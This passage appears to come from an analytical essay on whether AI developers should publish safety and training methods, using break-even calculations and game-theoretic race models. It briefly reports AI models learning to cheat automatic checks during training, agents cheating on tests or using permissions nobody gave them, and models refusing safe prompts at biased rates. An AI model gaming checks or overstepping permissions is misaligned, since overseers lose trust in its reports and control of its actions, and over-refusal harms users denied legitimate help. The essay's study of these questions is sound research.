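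The data probably explains this. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred as the less harmful of two. They found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a sensible answer. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers chose them because the alternatives were worse.

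After the training, the GPT-2 model also refused safe prompts at different rates depending on which group of people they mentioned. It refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. When the researchers removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, the model's refusal rate fell from 33.7% to 23.2% on safe prompts and from 61.2% to 49.2% on unsafe ones.

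These models were tiny by current standards, and counting apologetic phrases is a crude way to measure safety. The researchers also labelled the answers themselves, with only one person judging each. A follower with a stronger base model and better data should do better, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes largely from poor data and oversimplified goals. Their audit, in which outsiders found faults in a published method, was possible only because Anthropic had released the dataset.

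### Taking the usefulness without the safety

The experiment also shows how easily a developer can leave safety out. The only step required was to delete part of the dataset, and the models trained on the remaining helpfulness data answered nearly every unsafe prompt.

How much safety a follower can leave out depends on the kind of method. A follower that uses general preference training can drop the harmlessness comparisons, but training for usefulness will still make its model somewhat safer. For example, preference training made InstructGPT invent facts less often. A follower that wants customers to trust its model has good reason to seek that improvement, even if it doesn't care about catastrophic risks.

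Refusal training is much easier to leave out, because it does little to make a model more useful. A paper can make it cheaper, but followers will adopt it only if they want their models to refuse harmful requests, whether out of concern for safety or because customers, regulators or prospective employees demand it. The pressures in Amodei's race to the top therefore matter most for this kind of method.

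Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no separate safety component to remove, and it can create new problems because a model rewarded for passing automatic checks may learn to pass them by cheating. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. If a leader published such a method but kept its defences against cheating secret, a follower's model could become more useful but less safe.

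## Weighing a shorter lead against safer followers

Premise 5 is easy to defend if followers copy only the useful part of a published method, because they then gain little safety. If they also copy the part that improves safety, a developer has to compare the reduction in risk that followers get from the method with the reduction the leader would have achieved in the months of lead it loses.

### A break-even calculation

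Let r be the risk of catastrophe from followers' models, in percentage points, and s the share of that risk that the method removes. Let d be the months of lead that the leader loses, k the points of risk it removes in each month of lead it spends on safety, and p the chance that it would spend the lost months that way. Publication is worthwhile if

s × r > p × k × d

Suppose, using invented numbers, that followers' models carry 5 points of risk and that the method removes 10% of it. Suppose also that publication shortens the leader's lead by two months, and that each month of safety work removes 0.5 points. Publication then cuts followers' risk by 0.5 points. The leader gives up p × 1 point, where p is the probability that it would have spent those two months on safety work, so publication lowers the total risk if p is below 50%. The same threshold applies if p is the share of its lead that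 a leader uses for safety, so a leader that uses a quarter should publish.

A useful method also changes how widely followers' models spread. If the extra usefulness raises followers' risk by 5% through wider deployment, that risk becomes

5 × 0.90 × 1.05 = 4.725 points

The risk falls by only 0.275 points, and the threshold for p drops to 27.5%. If wider deployment raises the risk by about 11%, followers are no safer.

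The value of s should also count only the safety that followers gain from publication. Suppose the 5 points of risk are spread evenly over five years, and followers would have found the method themselves a year later. Publication then removes 10% of one year's risk, which is 2% of the total, or 0.1 points. The threshold falls to 10%, unless the leader also loses those months of lead at a time when it has little use for them.

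Nobody has measured k or r, but an economic model gives some idea of how they are related. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model sums the monthly rates of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H. In the main scenario, that probability is 75% at full speed, and one more month of delay by all three companies lowers H by 0.083. In a milder scenario, where the probability is 25%, the same delay lowers H by 0.017.

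If only one of the three companies delays and the others do not react, it achieves about a third of this reduction. That is 0.7 percentage points per month in the main scenario and 0.4 in the milder one, close to the invented 0.5. But the same assumptions put the risk from the other two companies far above 5 points, because they contribute two thirds of H, or 0.92 in the main scenario. A published method that removed 10% of this would lower H by 0.092, while two months of delay by one company would lower it by 0.055. Publishing would therefore lower H more, even if the leader were certain to use the months for safety. The same is true in the milder scenario, and the break-even value of s is about 6% in both.

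These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example, and a 10% reduction may be generous. But they show a weakness in the case for secrecy. If a month of caution is worth a lot, then AI is very dangerous, and so are the followers' models. A defender of premise 5 cannot assume a high k and a low r without explaining why only the leader's models are dangerous.

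The break-even calculation omits both the benefits of followers' models and the danger of one company or country monopolising powerful AI. It treats each paper separately, although ten papers that each shorten the lead by a week would together shorten it by more than two months. It also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour when AI becomes safer.

### When better safety leads to more risk

A developer with a safer method may release a more powerful model than it otherwise would, just as a driver in a safer car may drive faster. This is called risk compensation. Robert Trager and four colleagues studied it in a 2022 model of competing companies, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes. Each company chooses between safety and performance. A company might accept a 10% chance of disaster to reach a certain performance. If a breakthrough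 then halves that chance, the company can keep the same performance at a 5% risk or build a more powerful system at the original 10%. Competition pushes it towards the more powerful system, which can cancel the breakthrough's entire safety benefit.

Companies that already build the most powerful system they can are an exception. They can't increase performance any further, so any safety improvement they adopt lowers the risk. In the model, a breakthrough can also leave everyone worse off, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

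Risk compensation should therefore be weakest among careless followers, but they may not adopt the method at all. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. This argument works for safeguards that take time or reduce performance, but not for RLHF, which careless companies adopt because it helps sell their products.

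Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a safety improvement can put two rival states in more danger. In their model, each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology, and may advance a level in any period. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the third level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e measures enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

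In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states wait, and if they draw level, they use only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version immediately. A safety advance that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% raises the overall risk of disaster, because it makes both states willing to use that version. Further cuts lower the overall risk, since both states are already using it.

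Stafford and colleagues proved this pattern for states that are level, under certain conditions on the weaker version's performance and safety. When one state was ahead, they relied on numerical calculations. They assumed that each state can see the other's knowledge and that a disaster is worse than losing. Where several outcomes were stable, they considered the one with the least risk. The perverse effect matters less when enmity is high, because hostile states are more likely to be using the riskiest version already.

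This suggests that, among AI developers, risk compensation mainly affects those that hold something back for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused training or cancelled a release for this reason. If a published method seemed to solve the problem that caused a pause, the next pause could be shorter. There is much less evidence that the leading open-weight developers hold models back, so a safety method would probably keep more of its effect if they adopted it.

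Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much of a safety gain is lost when competitors race without agreed limits. If safety research became 25% more productive for everyone, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed. Instead, they raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain. If followers cancelled 30% of the hypothetical 10% reduction in the same way, s would be 7% and the first threshold for p would fall from 50% to 35%.

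Safety progress can also make restraint easier. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development. A disaster can happen only while the leading model is above the threshold. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its competitor's. If the danger above the threshold is a constant rate λ, then

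- racing is stable and lasting restraint is not if λ < (1 − g)(α − β)
- restraint is stable and racing is not if λ > (1 − g)α

When λ is between these limits, both racing and restraint are stable. For example, when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A λ of 0.45 is below both, so the companies race. If g rises to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The same λ is now above both, so the companies restrain themselves.

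In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research makes it less dangerous to gamble on a powerful technology, so more states take the gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the level of capability that companies can reach safely, so they give up less by waiting. A method that makes current AI systems safe fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better, while a partial fix for a much more powerful system fits Stafford and colleagues' model better. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results substantially reduce the risk, or work on making less powerful versions of the technology safe.

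### Whether a smaller gap is more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues found that whether losing lead is harmful depends on the follower, whereas the break-even calculation assumes it always is. A follower far behind has little chance of winning even if it neglects safety, so it may give up. A closer follower that badly wants to avoid losing may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely, and it behaves more cautiously.

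The gap is more dangerous than a tie if the enmity between the competitors and the chance that the follower's less advanced technology works are together high enough. Otherwise the tie is at least as dangerous. When the gap is more dangerous, publication could reduce risk by closing it, even before counting the safety that followers gain. But greater openness could also turn a follower with no real chance into a dangerous one. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about whether to close gaps, and would rather reduce enmity.

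An experiment gives weak support to the idea that developers who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people raced by repeatedly choosing Safe or Unsafe development. Choosing Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, and players copied an opponent who had just chosen Unsafe. These results came from exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

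Gan goes further and argues that complete openness would remove the reason to race. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, no company could get ahead, and each company's research would move all of them towards danger equally. In the main scenario, the companies would then slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, the race would take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

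A single leader cannot bring this about by publishing its own papers, because the result requires every company to publish everything without delay. Gan notes that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that findings also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. The result supports an agreement to publish, but it gives little guidance to a company whose competitors are not publishing.

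### Solving the problems that everyone can see

Some critics would oppose publication even if it did not change the lead. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers understand from problems that they overlook or find obscure. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a model while they can see an unsolved problem with it, so solving that problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

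RLHF is good at fixing very visible problems, such as a chatbot threatening its users, but does little for less visible ones. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists some of these, including the possibility that AI systems will lack the philosophical competence to help with safety research or to avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes.

This argument adds to the calculation a loss that does not depend on p or d. If the method brings deployment forward by a month across the whole field, and a month of general delay is worth 0.5 points, the loss cancels the 0.5 points that followers gained in the first example.

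The most common reply to Dai is that leading developers do not wait to fix faults before deploying their models. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. If companies deploy models with obvious faults anyway, the need to fix those faults does not delay them. The training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 support Dai's argument somewhat more than the Grok example does.

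Dai also gives a version of Christiano's reply, that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can work on hidden ones. Dai answers that some problems may be even more hidden, and that working on those would be safer and more valuable.

The argument counts more against doing the research than against publishing it. A leader that has already solved a visible problem can deploy its model sooner whether or not it publishes. Publishing speeds up deployment by followers only if they were also waiting for a solution, and the followers with the weakest safeguards seem to delay deployment the least.

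### Applying the test to different methods

The table applies the calculation to several methods, again with r = 5 points and k = 0.5 points. All the inputs are invented but follow the evidence on what each kind of method does. "Wider deployment" is the percentage by which extra use raises followers' risk.

| Method | Risk removed (s) | Wider deployment | Months of lead lost (d) | Change in followers' risk | Publish if p is below |
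|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement of general preference training | 4% | 2% | 0.5 | −0.10 points | 42% |
| Better refusal training | 2% | 0% | 0.1 | −0.10 points | any value |
| Verifiable rewards, with no defence against cheating | 0% | 10% | 4 | +0.50 points | never |
| More reliable agents, slightly wider use | 15% | 5% | 3 | −0.54 points | 36% |
| More reliable agents, much wider use | 15% | 15% | 3 | −0.11 points | 8% |

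The case for publication is clearest for refusal training. Publishing it hardly helps a follower catch up, so even if it removed only 1% of followers' risk, the gain would match the largest possible loss from a shorter lead. The benefit is smaller for open-weight models because users can remove the refusals.

If the only aim is to reduce risk, the case for withholding is clearest for a new algorithm for verifiable rewards. The table's figures rest on the assumption that publication shortens the lead by four months, roughly the time between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. A leader that publishes such an algorithm anyway should include its defences against cheating, which add safety and probably shorten its lead only slightly more.

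General preference training falls in between, since publishing a refinement shortens the lead only a little and makes followers only a little safer. A leader that uses about a quarter of its lead for safety should publish the refinement shown in the table, while one that uses half should not.

The hard case is a method that makes agents more reliable, for example by stopping them from deleting other people's files, cheating on tests or using permissions that nobody gave them. Companies would pay more for such agents and trust them with more work. If the method halves serious mistakes per task but customers assign three times as many tasks, the total number of serious mistakes rises by half. A reliable agent is also more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. In the table, raising the effect of wider deployment from 5% to 15% lowers the threshold from 36% to 8%, so a small error in predicting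 demand can reverse the decision.

Extra usefulness may still help a careful follower. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that capability research can increase the safety budget of a reasonable developer in a hurry. Once its model is useful enough, such a developer can trade some usefulness for safety. A follower that only wants to catch up would keep all the usefulness. The leader therefore needs to know which developers are likely to use the method, since it cannot choose them if it publishes.

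### Alternatives to full publication

A developer can delay a paper, as Google DeepMind has reportedly done since at least April 2025. That month, the Financial Times described a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers also needed several approvals before publishing. The reported purpose was to protect Google's competitive position, not to gain time for safety work.

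An embargo reduces both the safety that followers gain from publication and the lead that the leader loses. In the earlier example, a follower had a method working in month 9 with the paper and would have had it working in month 20 without it. A six-month embargo moves the first date to month 15, so publication speeds the follower up by 5 months instead of 11. A delay therefore makes most sense when the leader needs its lead for a limited time, for example while it tests a dangerous new model. The measured lead of closed models over open-weight ones is also about six months, so an open-weight follower may have nearly caught up with the model that first used the method by the time the paper appears.

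A developer can also publish its tests and safety data but keep the training recipe private. Followers could then check their models for the same faults, and customers and governments could compare developers. Tests help a follower much less than a recipe does. But a follower can train its model on public test questions and make it appear safer than it is, so the developer should keep some questions private. How much a developer gives away also depends on which data it publishes. If Anthropic had released only the harmlessness comparisons from its Helpful and Harmless dataset, it would have given away less of what makes a model useful.

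Test results for unreleased models may be especially valuable. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company that breaks its word can build a larger lead before its competitor notices. A leader can disclose these results without explaining how it trained an unreleased model.

Private sharing lets a leading developer choose who receives a method. It suits information that attackers could misuse, such as a new jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Developers could share privately through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. According to Gan, the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards and share best practices. The accord is voluntary, includes no Chinese developer, and may raise antitrust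 concerns.

Choosing which competitors to share a method with is difficult. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examined a related question, which competitor an outsider should subsidise to make a race safer. A subsidy often helps if it goes to a developer that is much more careful than the others, but it can often do harm if that developer is only somewhat more careful. A method that makes models more useful works much like a subsidy, so sharing it only with slightly more careful competitors could also backfire.

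A leader can also ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, since each side loses by breaking it. But when the rewards for winning are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and follower is the right size. The leader would also need a way to check that the follower was keeping its promise.

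Research on such checks is one of the safer things for rivals to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation in different areas would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It concludes that methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, may be suitable areas. Neither makes a model noticeably better at the tasks customers use it for, so sharing them should reduce a developer's lead very little.

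### What secrecy costs safety research

Secrecy prevents outside audits like Chehbouni and colleagues' audit of Anthropic's harmlessness data. Such audits also help the leader, a benefit not included in the break-even calculation. If outsiders found a fault, and fixing it lowered the risk from the leader's own models by 0.2 points, the threshold would rise from 27.5% to 47.5%.

Rules meant to protect commercial secrets can also suppress evidence about safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A policy designed for safety would instead delay the methods that make models more capable and release evidence of faults quickly, after giving the affected company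 time to fix anything that attackers could exploit.

A company that keeps its methods secret may also lose researchers it needs for safety work. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports an analysis by Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers thought DeepMind's stricter publication rules might have weakened one of the main reasons to work there. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also become much less open about how they train their models, so pay, computing power or the choice of projects may explain the moves just as well.
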